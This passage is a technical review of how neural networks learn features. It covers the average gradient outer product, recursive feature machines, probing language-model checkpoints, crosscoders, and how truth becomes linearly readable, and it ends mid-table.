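Neural networks trained on the same tasks learned similar stripes, and the correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96. To test whether the stripes mattered, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random striped matrix before training. Networks trained on 17.5% of all sums reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the transformed data, but had not done so after 3,000 passes without the transformation.

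Barak and colleagues had found similar gradual progress behind sudden jumps in performance on parities. But Mallinar and colleagues' two measures of progress require knowing the result, either the pattern of stripes or the final AGOP. When they trained one RFM on two arithmetic tasks at once, it learned the tasks at different times.

Pasternak found that RFMs did considerably worse than neural networks on modular arithmetic when some training labels were wrong, when some kinds of example were much more common than others, or when the numbers had a complicated encoding. Changing the training labels in a particular way closed much of the gap. So models that learn similar features on clean data may still differ in what they can learn from messy data.

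### Why gradient descent tends to align the two matrices

Nothing in the definition of gradient descent mentions the AGOP. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain the connection by moving the sensitivity from the layer's input to its output. Let K be the AGOP with respect to the product Wh instead of h. By the chain rule,

AGOP = WᵀKW.

If K is the identity, this equals WᵀW and the ansatz holds trivially. In trained networks K is usually far from the identity, so the match needs another explanation. In one task, replacing K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.53. The weights must therefore have lined up with K during training.

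To see how, consider the first moments of training. Each example changes W by a multiple of its error times ghᵀ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to Wh. The vectors g are also what K consists of, so the changes to W point in directions that K already weights heavily. Let X hold the training inputs as rows, R the errors on its diagonal, and 𝒦 the dot products between the vectors g of different examples. If ΔW is the total change in W so far, then at the very start

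ΔWᵀΔW ∝ XᵀR𝒦RX and ΔWᵀKΔW ∝ XᵀR𝒦²RX.

The only difference is that the second expression contains 𝒦 squared. A matrix and its square have the same main directions, so these two products are often very similar.

Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between them approaches 1 for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer when the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The theorem also requires the target to have a linear part, so it doesn't cover parities. They also constructed other datasets on which the correlation was low at the start of training.

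The changes to the weights align with sensitivity almost immediately, but the full weights still include their random initial values. The ansatz holds for the full weights only once the changes outweigh these initial values, which happens sooner if the initial weights are small. If they are large, WᵀW may stay close to the identity throughout training, as in the kernel regime. In the attention layers of a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, the changes also matched sensitivity consistently better than the full weights did.

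### What amplification does to a class of inputs

When a classifier trains for long enough, the activations of all inputs in a class tend to bunch around the class mean, which is called *neural collapse*. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník et al., 2024) shows that the AGOP alone can produce this collapse.

The linear case is the simplest. Suppose f(x) = βᵀx gives the correct label y for every training example. The AGOP is ββᵀ, and multiplying an example by it gives

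ββᵀx = βy.

The result depends only on the label, so all examples of a class map to the same point after one step. For nonlinear kernels, the same paper proves that alternating AGOP steps with random layers brings the data exponentially closer to collapse, up to a small error, under certain conditions on the data and the kernels.

Trained networks behave similarly. In networks that started from small weights, most of the reduction in variation within each class came from the part of the weight matrix that determines WᵀW, not from the ReLU. The correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP averaged about 0.74 in two of these networks, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance.

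Collapse makes the training target very easy to probe, because the gap between classes grows relative to the spread within them. It makes distinctions that do not affect the target harder to probe. In a classifier of cat and dog photographs, for example, complete collapse would make the animal's colour unreadable. The theory suggests that distinctions with no effect on prediction can also fade in a language model, but it gives no reason to expect collapse onto a few points, because the model has to predict a different distribution of next tokens for almost every context.

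### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with only two inputs:

f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two ReLU units can compute this exactly, with one unit for each input, so WᵀW is the identity. Suppose each input is equally likely to be positive or negative. The gradient is then (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), each for a quarter of the inputs, and the AGOP is

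¼ × [2 1; 1 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its off-diagonal entries are not zero, because both inputs sometimes matter at the same time. As a result, the output is more sensitive to x₁ + x₂ than to x₁ − x₂, by a factor of three. The network amplifies both directions equally, and no power of the AGOP can match that.

The mismatch is small, since the cosine between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP is still 0.97. Wider networks can also represent the same function in ways that satisfy the ansatz. But the example shows that the ansatz cannot be an exact law for nonlinear networks.

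Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a much more serious failure. The target is

y = 0.02 x₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

and all but about one in 100,000 of the examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At this point the output is slightly sensitive to x₁ and x₂ and completely insensitive to x₃ and x₄. The rare examples take all combinations of 0, 1 and 2, and on these x₃ and x₄ usually matter far more. Averaged over all the data, the diagonal entries of the AGOP are about 0.0004 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.000017 for x₃ and x₄. The weights show the reverse, because the network needs much larger weights to produce x₃x₄ than to produce 0.02 x₁x₂. After a million training steps, the cosine between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068.

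The data in this example are artificial, but safety concepts can have a similar profile. Whether a request is dangerous may hardly affect most of what a model writes but completely change its answer in a few cases. The average sensitivity to such a concept could be tiny even if the model's weights amplify it strongly. A low AGOP value on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model has no prominent direction for a rare concept.

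### An exact formula for the end of training

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived a formula that has to hold when training with weight decay has converged. They call it the *Features at Convergence Theorem*, or FACT. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i. At a stationary point, where the gradient of the full loss with respect to W is zero,

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

The derivation is short.

1. Let gᵢ now be the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to Whᵢ. Setting the full gradient to zero gives λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.
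2. Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. The first term becomes λWᵀW.
3. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is ∇ₕℓᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input.
4. Subtract the sum from both sides and divide by λ.

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so a direction can stay amplified only if the remaining errors keep pushing the weights the other way. FACT measures that push. It applies to any layer that multiplies activations by a matrix, and unlike the ansatz it has no exponent to choose. In the example with x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, its cosine with WᵀW was 0.994, compared with 1 at an exact stationary point. In networks trained on two standard image datasets, FACT generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did.

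The linear example shows why the two formulas often agree. Suppose the network has two balanced layers and its inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. For a mode of strength s that the network has learned to size a, the square root of the AGOP gives a, and FACT gives a(s − a)/λ. At convergence, weight decay leaves an error of s − a = λ, so FACT also gives a. For example, if s = 4 and λ = 0.5, both give 3.5.

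Updating an RFM with FACT instead of the AGOP makes little difference. On 120 tabular datasets, the average accuracy was 85.2% with FACT and 85.1% with the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for a common family of kernels, both updates sum the same products of training examples and differ only in how they measure the similarity of each pair. In modular arithmetic, the two measures were almost proportional.

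### Finding directions and then reweighting them

In linear RFMs, the features can be followed round by round. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) solves a version in which each round fits a linear function with a penalty λ on large weights, for inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With unlimited data, the first update finds all the directions that matter, and later updates only change how much weight each one gets.

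Write c for the weight of a direction, which is 1 at the start, and s for its strength in the target. Their recursion is then

c_next = √(ε + s²(c/(c + λ))²),

where ε is a small constant that keeps weights from reaching zero. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, it gives the following weights.

| Strength s | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.37 | 3.48 | 3.50 |
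| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The direction with no effect on the target drops to the minimum immediately. The one with strength 0.4 affects the target, and the first update picks it out, but later updates almost eliminate it because its strength is below λ. The two strong directions approach s − λ, the same values as in the linear network with weight decay. The stronger one converges faster, because each update shrinks its distance from the limit to about an eighth, compared with a half for the weaker one.

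With n examples and d inputs, the features deviate from this ideal path by an error at most proportional to √(d/n). The error does not build up from round to round, even though every round uses the same data. If the inputs are correlated, the directions may rotate between rounds, and the exact solution no longer applies.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the method on about a billion examples from web pages, with the task of predicting a word from the words around it. The first update already gave some directions much larger weights than others and changed which words were nearest neighbours. Later updates kept changing these neighbours. Real text does not satisfy the assumptions of the theory, so this is only a rough parallel.

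These rounds also don't correspond to checkpoints in a network's training, because an RFM fits its whole training set before it updates any features, while a network learns its features and predictions together. The first update of a linear RFM recovers both strong and weak directions, but in a network the strong ones emerge long before the weak ones.

### What follows for timing

The ansatz relates amplification to sensitivity but does not determine when either grows. This is clearest in the balanced linear network, where the ansatz holds throughout training, including at initialisation. With two layers, a mode of size a has an AGOP value of a² and an amplification of a. Both are tiny at first and rise together along the S-shaped curve that Saxe and colleagues derived. The timing of that rise depends on how common the pattern is and how much it helps prediction.

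The AGOP predicts that a network will not amplify directions its output ignores, but it measures only what the current network ignores. A mode that has only reached a size of 0.001 has an AGOP value of 0.000001, even if the network is about to learn it. Gradient descent will amplify the direction later if doing so can reduce the remaining errors. So the AGOP at one checkpoint poorly predicts which concepts will be prominent at the next.

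FACT has a different problem, which is that it may not match the weights until late in training. In the image experiments by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, its correlation with the weights was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The linear example shows how this can happen. With modes of strength 4 and 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, WᵀW is about diag(4, 0.5) when the network has finished learning the strong mode and half learned the weak one, but the formula gives diag(4, 2500). The formula's value for each mode, a(s − a)/λ, is proportional to how fast the mode is growing, apart from the small effect of weight decay. So before convergence, the formula is largest for the modes the network is learning fastest rather than those it has already learned. Whether this also holds in language models is an open question.

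Developers often train language models with weight decay, but they usually stop pretraining while the loss is still falling, so FACT may not hold for the finished model. Post-training then changes the loss and the data, so convergence has to start again.

The theory does give a rough timescale for the disappearance of a useless direction. If a direction v in a layer's input has no relation to the errors, gradient descent doesn't change Wv, and weight decay shrinks it in proportion to e^(−λt). With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, Wv halves about every 6,900 steps. At a stationary point, FACT implies that Wv is exactly 0 if the loss on every training example is insensitive to v through this layer.

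That still would not remove the direction from a transformer's residual stream. The stream is a running sum, so a concept can pass through many layers that don't use it. A probe there may read the concept well even though no weight matrix amplifies it. The ansatz therefore mainly predicts which directions a layer's weights make prominent, and it puts much weaker limits on what a probe can decode.

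## Does probe accuracy show when a model learned a concept?

To find out when a concept becomes linearly readable, researchers run the same labelled texts through a model's checkpoints and train a new probe on the activations at each one. They then plot the probe's score on held-out texts against the training step. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post, uses a typical design. At each checkpoint, it subtracts the mean activation for safe texts from the mean for harmful texts at one layer, and scores the resulting direction by AUC. It uses the layer that worked best in the finished assistant, so if harm was readable earlier in a different layer, it would seem to become readable later than it did.

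Each checkpoint needs its own probe, because an old one can fail if the activations have merely rotated.

The resulting curve shows when the concept became readable to this kind of probe. The curve alone doesn't show that the model learned the concept at that point, because it can also rise for other reasons.

### Other reasons for a rising curve

A rise in probe accuracy may only show that the model has learned more about individual words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They used sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The dogs near the gate". Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and a rule that looked only at the last word before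 the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% once a model with 410 million parameters had trained for about 1,000 steps. About two-thirds of the probe's gain over guessing could therefore come from recognising the last word before the verb.

A general change in the activations can also improve a probe's score. Suppose all activations double in length during training. The classes are no easier to separate, but a probe with a penalty on large weights will fit the labels better, because smaller weights now produce the same outputs. The AUC of a difference-of-means probe would not change.

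A probe's score can depend heavily on how the probe is trained. Wang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the logarithm of a token's frequency, which averaged −6.93. With their learning rate and number of steps, the probe's offset could move only about 1.46 from zero. The probe's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was −2.99. When they subtracted the average from the targets before training, R² rose to 0.83, although the correlation between predictions and targets rose only from 0.91 to 0.93.

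Finally, the probe may be memorising. An activation usually encodes which word the model has just read, so a probe with enough training data can learn the label of each common word separately, without finding anything that words with the same label share.

### Baselines, control labels and interventions

The simplest check is to run the same probe on the untrained network, since random features can make some concepts readable without training. Wang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint is nearly an untrained baseline because it comes after a single training step. A rise in probe accuracy above that level requires training, but it may reflect better word features rather than the concept itself.

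Hewitt and Liang introduced control labels in 2019 to measure memorisation. Each word gets a random label, so "run" might always be labelled an adjective and "bank" always a verb, and a second probe learns these labels. The real probe's *selectivity* is its score minus the control probe's score.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the control scores changed very little during training. Subtracting them mostly moved the curves up or down without changing when they rose, so memorisation probably didn't cause the rise. For two grammatical concepts, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint, because a random label for each word was easier to read than the grammar. The shape of a selectivity curve can therefore be informative even when its level is not.

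Control labels don't rule out that a probe improved only because the model learned better word features. If a model learns that "poison" and "bomb" are both dangerous, a harm probe will improve and the control probe will not, even if the model represents nothing about the writer's intent. Detecting this requires a baseline classifier given only the words, or test texts whose words don't reveal the label.

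Researchers can also use a transfer test, training the probe on statements about cities at every checkpoint and testing it on statements about medicine. If accuracy on cities rises long before accuracy on medicine, the early rise probably came from something specific to cities. Poor transfer alone does not prove that the model lacks a shared direction.

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the concept. Researchers can remove a direction as well as add one. Elazar and colleagues removed directions that probes had found and measured how much the model's predictions changed. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, points out that successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour, not that the model normally depends on it.

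The result of an intervention at one checkpoint may not hold at another. The post quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. To show when a model began to use a concept, researchers would have to intervene at every checkpoint.

### Is the loss sensitive to the concept?

Wang and colleagues wanted to know when the training objective acts on a concept, rather than when a probe can read it. Their measure combines a probe with the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which they compute from the gradients of the next-token loss at a layer instead of the gradients of the model's output.

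1. Train a probe at one layer of one checkpoint and find the directions it uses.
2. Compute the AGOP, G, from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text.
3. Calculate what share of the squared gradients lies along the probe's directions: π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G), where the columns of U are those directions and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
4. Do the same for a control probe with random labels.

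*Concept Energy* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

CE = log₂(π_real / π_control).

The measure is 0 if the loss is equally sensitive to the concept's directions and the control's, and 1 if it is twice as sensitive to the concept's. In the 410-million-parameter model, the median from step 64 onwards was 0.38 for parts of speech (a ratio of about 1.3) and 1.01 for token frequency.

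The experiments covered 19 public checkpoints of two Pythia models. The 12 concepts included word frequencies, grammatical roles and broad categories of meaning such as person or place, but not truth, harm or deception. Concept Energy was near zero for the first 32 training steps and positive in about 90% of measurements after that.

Wang and colleagues then compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. The peak usually came first, but the order depended on which point of the energy curve they used. The table shows how many concepts had the energy event before, at about the same time as, or after the steepest rise.

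| Energy event | Pythia, 410 million (before / same / after) | Pythia, 1 billion (before / same / after) |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45% of the energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and choosing the first peak makes the date earlier. Parts of speech are the clearest case because their curves had exactly one peak in every layer of both models. That peak coincided with the probe's improvement in the smaller model and came after it in the larger one. The evidence that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept before a probe can read it is therefore fairly weak.

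In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, the loss gradient along a mode's direction in the hidden layer is proportional to q(s − pq). It starts small because q is small, and becomes small again once the error has gone. The same expression determines how fast p grows, so the gradient peaks when the mode's activations are moving apart fastest. This theory predicts a single peak with no clear lead, as for parts of speech. A concept spread over several modes could have several peaks. The comparison is only an analogy, though. Concept Energy is also a share, so it can rise because the loss has become less sensitive to everything else.

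High Concept Energy does not prove that the model is learning the concept at that moment. The AGOP adds up squared gradients, so it can be large even if different examples push the activations in opposite directions and the pushes cancel out. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating high Concept Energy as evidence that the model uses the concept.

They compared some of the curves with the model's behaviour. For verb agreement in the smaller model, the probe improved fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,414. The step at which the model "learned" agreement is therefore almost five times as high when measured by behaviour as when measured by the probe.

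A probe can also stay accurate after the model's behaviour has changed. The two models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128, then moved away as the models used context more. The probes still recovered word frequency at the end of training.

### Features shared across checkpoints

Probes can only find concepts that someone has labeled, but a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. However, autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce different lists, and it is hard to tell which features correspond.

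A *crosscoder* solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints. It reads the activations of all the checkpoints on the same text, computes a single list of feature values f, and reconstructs the activation at checkpoint c as

x̂_c = W_c f + b_c.

Each feature has one value per piece of text, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate direction for each checkpoint. If the direction's length is near zero at a checkpoint, the feature is missing there.

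Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. To find features that help with subject–verb agreement, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and they compared these estimates across checkpoints.

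In Pythia, accuracy on agreement rose from chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, or roughly 500 steps, the important features included detectors for word pieces such as "-ists" and for the single noun "woman". By 4 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had become important. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs mattered mostly at the end, after 286 billion tokens. Across the models, Bayazit and colleagues describe a gradual shift from features tied to particular tokens or languages to more universal ones.

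This looks like the reverse of the order in linear networks, which usually learn broad distinctions first, but the two results may be compatible. A common word piece is also a strong pattern in the data, and crosscoders favour narrow features because they allow only a few to be active at a time. A broad distinction could already be present as a combination of narrow features.

A feature's importance could fall and later recover. For one that detects the word piece "man", 52% of its total estimated effect was at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end of training. OLMo's activations also kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although its accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion.

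The dates are coarse, because each crosscoder covered only two or three checkpoints. People also have to work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most. The method needs no concept labels, but Bayazit and colleagues still needed a task with right and wrong answers to decide which features mattered. Very early checkpoints are especially difficult because earlier work found that sparse autoencoders do poorly on random networks. However, these crosscoders reconstructed the early checkpoints fairly well.

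A sparse dictionary may also miss a concept that a probe can read. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection on two Gemma 2 models, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. It did not test crosscoders, but they rely on the same kind of sparse reconstruction.

### Recursive feature machines as concept extractors

A recursive feature machine (RFM), the kernel method that reweights its inputs with the AGOP, can replace an ordinary probe. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin used RFMs to extract concept vectors from language models in a study published in *Science* in February 2026. They kept the language model frozen and trained an RFM to predict from one layer's activations whether a prompt contains the concept. They then took the top eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP, which is the direction in activation space to which the RFM's prediction is most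 sensitive.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the team identified and steered 512 concepts in five classes. Extracting a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of "conspiracy theorist", which the RFM would learn from 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations made the model answer like a conspiracy theorist.

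*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compared how well RFMs and ordinary probes detect hallucinated, harmful, toxic and untruthful text on seven benchmarks. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using each method's best single layer. The F1 score combines the share of positives that a detector finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

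| Benchmark | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucinated answers) | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| HaluEval, transfer to general hallucinations | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| FAVA (hallucinations) | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| HaluEval-Wild (prompts likely to cause hallucinations) | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
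| ToxicChat (toxic text) | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| TruthGen (untruthful text) | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

The RFM did best on four benchmarks, and one of the ordinary probes did best on the other three. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between random splits of the data. The RFM's advantage was clearer in the transfer test. Logistic regression was slightly better on the original question-answering task, but when the researchers reused the directions for hallucinations in general, the RFM was 82% accurate and logistic regression was 71% accurate.

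Combining layers often helped more than changing the probe. On ToxicChat, the RFM's score rose from 0.566 to 0.722 when a second RFM combined the predictions from all layers. The best combinations usually used an RFM to make each layer's predictions or to combine them, but those that used only linear probes came close on most benchmarks.

These results are good evidence that directions for many concepts exist in trained models and that people can use them, but they do not test the neural feature ansatz for those models. The ansatz relates a layer's weights to the AGOP of the language model itself. These results use the AGOP of the RFM, a separate predictor trained on labels the researchers chose, and computing it does not require examining the language model's weights.

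The results also don't show when the model learned a concept, because the RFM is fitted only to the finished model. Researchers could fit it to every checkpoint instead, but it would then need the same controls as any other probe. Those controls would matter even more because the RFM is nonlinear and can fit more complicated patterns. Beaglehole and colleagues write that "it remains mysterious how these linear structures arise in training".

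They are also puzzled that the same direction works for both detection and steering. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart by their characters, so a direction that separates them may have nothing to do with translation. Yet adding such a direction can make a model answer in Chinese.

### The extraction method matters

Small choices can determine whether the method finds a usable direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, applied RFMs to the same 512 concepts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They changed only which token's activation they gave the RFM. Every prompt ended with the same few tokens announcing the assistant's turn, including a marker that opens the announcement and one that closes it.

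Steering the model with the opening marker worked for 74.5% of the fears, compared with only 10.3% for the closing marker. The closing marker worked better for moods, at 99.0% against 72.5%. The earlier work had used the closing marker, which gave 49.3% across all classes.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose a token separately for each layer, taking the one with the most attention to the words that evoke the concept. This raised the average to 78.2%. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention and steered only the layers where that attention was significant, which brought the success rate to about 95%. The choice of token affected ordinary probes and differences of means similarly.

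These figures are for steering, and detection may be less sensitive to the choice of token. But if information about a concept moves from one token to another during training, the accuracy of a probe that always reads the same token could suddenly rise or fall across checkpoints, even though the model represented the concept all along. The tokens that mark the assistant's turn are especially doubtful places to probe in pretraining checkpoints, because a model may hardly have seen them before post-training.

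Vectors for different concepts also overlap. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted 1,036 concept vectors from stories with the model Qwen3-8B and found that they varied mainly along about 10 independent directions. Their average is closely aligned with the strongest direction and has a cosine of about 0.3 with a direction that separates positive from negative product reviews. A vector for deception could therefore partly measure whether a text is unpleasant. Its score might start to rise across checkpoints when the model learns to represent sentiment, before the model represents anything specific to deception.

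## When does truth become readable in a language model?

Knowing whether a statement is true may barely help a model predict the next few words, but it may help more with later statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a theory on this idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They worked out how a very small transformer could learn to represent truth as a direction, followed the process during training, and then looked for the same pattern in checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

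### Why predicting text can reward tracking truth

The *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the next one better.

As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned really happened. Among the mentions the annotators were certain about, 2.1% were of events that had not happened. If these mentions were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be of such events about 0.04% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because an article can mention an event that did not happen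 without stating anything false, as when it reports that a strike was cancelled.

To isolate the effect, they invented a language in which every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as France and Japan, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct ("France Paris Japan Tokyo"). Otherwise both are random ("France Tokyo Japan Rome"). Each text therefore has a hidden *truth bit* that indicates whether its attributes are correct or random.

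Suppose a model has learned all the facts and has to predict y′ from a large number A of possible attributes.

1. If it ignores the truth bit, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ evenly. Its loss in bits is then −log₂ρ on true texts and log₂A − log₂(1 − ρ) on false ones.
2. If it uses the truth bit, it can be certain of the answer on true texts, for a loss of 0. On false texts it spreads its prediction evenly, for a loss of log₂A.
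3. The truth bit therefore saves −log₂ρ on true texts and −log₂(1 − ρ) on false ones. The average saving is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The model has to infer the bit from x and y, which is easy once it knows the facts, because a random attribute is almost never correct. The saving is 1 bit per text if half the texts are true, 0.081 bits if 99% are, 0.011 bits if 99.9% are, and nothing if all are. In real writing, one false statement does not guarantee another, so the saving must be smaller than the formula gives.

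### How stored facts turn into a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a transformer with one layer. Attention in this model simply averages over the tokens so far, and training changes only one matrix, W. Let e(z) be the vector that records that the model has read token z, and u(z) the vector that makes it predict z. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. After training, W has roughly the following effect on subjects and attributes:

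W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x)),  W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y),

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. If they all equal 1, adding the two results gives

- France Paris: −e(France) + u(Paris) + e(France) − u(Paris) = 0
- France Tokyo: −e(France) + u(Paris) + e(Japan) − u(Tokyo)

If the stored fact matches the statement, the two cancel. If not, four vectors remain, and their sum has length 2. Attention halves this sum, and the layer adds the result to two other vectors of length 1, one for the current token and one for its position. (W also responds to position, but those terms cancel if their coefficients are equal.) The total has length √2 ≈ 1.41 for the true statement and √3 ≈ 1.73 for the false one.

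A linear probe cannot yet read a difference in length. For example, "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" are true statements, while "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris" are false. Each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones. Any linear score therefore has the same total for both pairs, and cannot be higher for both true statements than for both false ones. A linear classifier cannot compute XOR for the same reason.

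The model then normalises the activation by dividing it by its length, as transformers routinely do to keep activations at a steady scale. The coordinate for position was 1 in both cases, but it is now 1/1.41 = 0.71 for true statements and 1/1.73 = 0.58 for false ones. A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every statement correctly.

Normalisation also lets the model use the difference. At x′, the leftover from x and y is again smaller if they matched, so dividing by the length leaves a stronger prediction for y′. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that after a true pair, the correct attribute of x′ gets the highest score. After a false pair, it ties with the correct attribute of x, and the model is less confident.

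In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found that normalisation plays a similar role in a different task. Their models, with about 4,000 parameters each, had to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The residual stream encoded a belief about the cause, and the final normalisation turned it into approximately the right probabilities, even for combinations held out of training. These networks are also tiny, so they show only that the mechanism occurs outside the four-token language.

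### Facts first, truth later

The cancellation requires stored facts, so the model has to learn the facts first. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with many subjects, three large steps of gradient descent are enough to produce the structure of W described above. The first two steps store the facts by reducing the loss on y. The third reduces the loss on y′ and adds the terms that let an attribute cancel against its subject.

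The third step works even if all the training texts are true. When the model has to predict the capital of Japan, its leftover prediction of Paris from earlier in the text interferes. In true texts, the token Paris always accompanies that leftover prediction, so gradient descent can use the token to cancel it. The cancellation fails on false statements, which makes them recognisable even though the model was never trained on any.

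Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, including the attention and the token vectors. The training data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true texts. At that point it gave the correct attribute just as high a probability in false texts, where y′ was random.

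Truth became linearly readable abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches. By then the model had processed nearly a million texts, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model began to use truth, becoming less confident in its predictions after a false pair. In Pythia, by contrast, verb agreement was readable by a probe long before the model's behaviour reflected it. As the theory predicts, the probe for truth was no better than chance on activations taken before the normalisation.

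Truth took longer to become readable when a higher share of texts were true. It still became readable when 99.9% of texts were true, but never when all of them were. The savings of 0.081, 0.011 and 0 bits fit this pattern. Linear networks also take longer to learn a distinction that is rarer or less useful for prediction. However, no formula yet gives the delay for a particular ρ.

The failure at 100% contradicts the simpler model, where attention was fixed. A model that can change its attention can remove the distraction more easily, by attending only to x′ and ignoring the earlier pair. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated that true texts push attention toward x′, and they saw this happen in training. Their calculation does not explain why a few false texts are enough to prevent it.

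The position of the truth signal also varied. In one-layer models with trainable attention, truth was much easier to read at x′ than at y, where the statement ends. Four of five three-layer models computed the truth bit at y and then copied it to x′. A probe that reads only the last token of a statement, as many truth probes do, could therefore miss a signal that the model computes one token later.

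Small, more ordinary transformers with up to nine layers, trained on pairs of English sentences, showed the same order. They memorised the facts quickly, then truth became readable and their confidence after false sentences fell. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not test whether different kinds of fact come to share a direction.

### Truth in Pythia's checkpoints

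Ravfogel and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B texts of four factual statements, in which the first three were either all true or all false. The probe had to tell which, so it measured whether the model represents the truth of the preceding statements rather than of the last one. They also recorded how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and how much more uncertain its prediction was after false statements than after true ones. The table gives this change in uncertainty as a difference in entropy, which is 0 if the model is equally uncertain in both cases.

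| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
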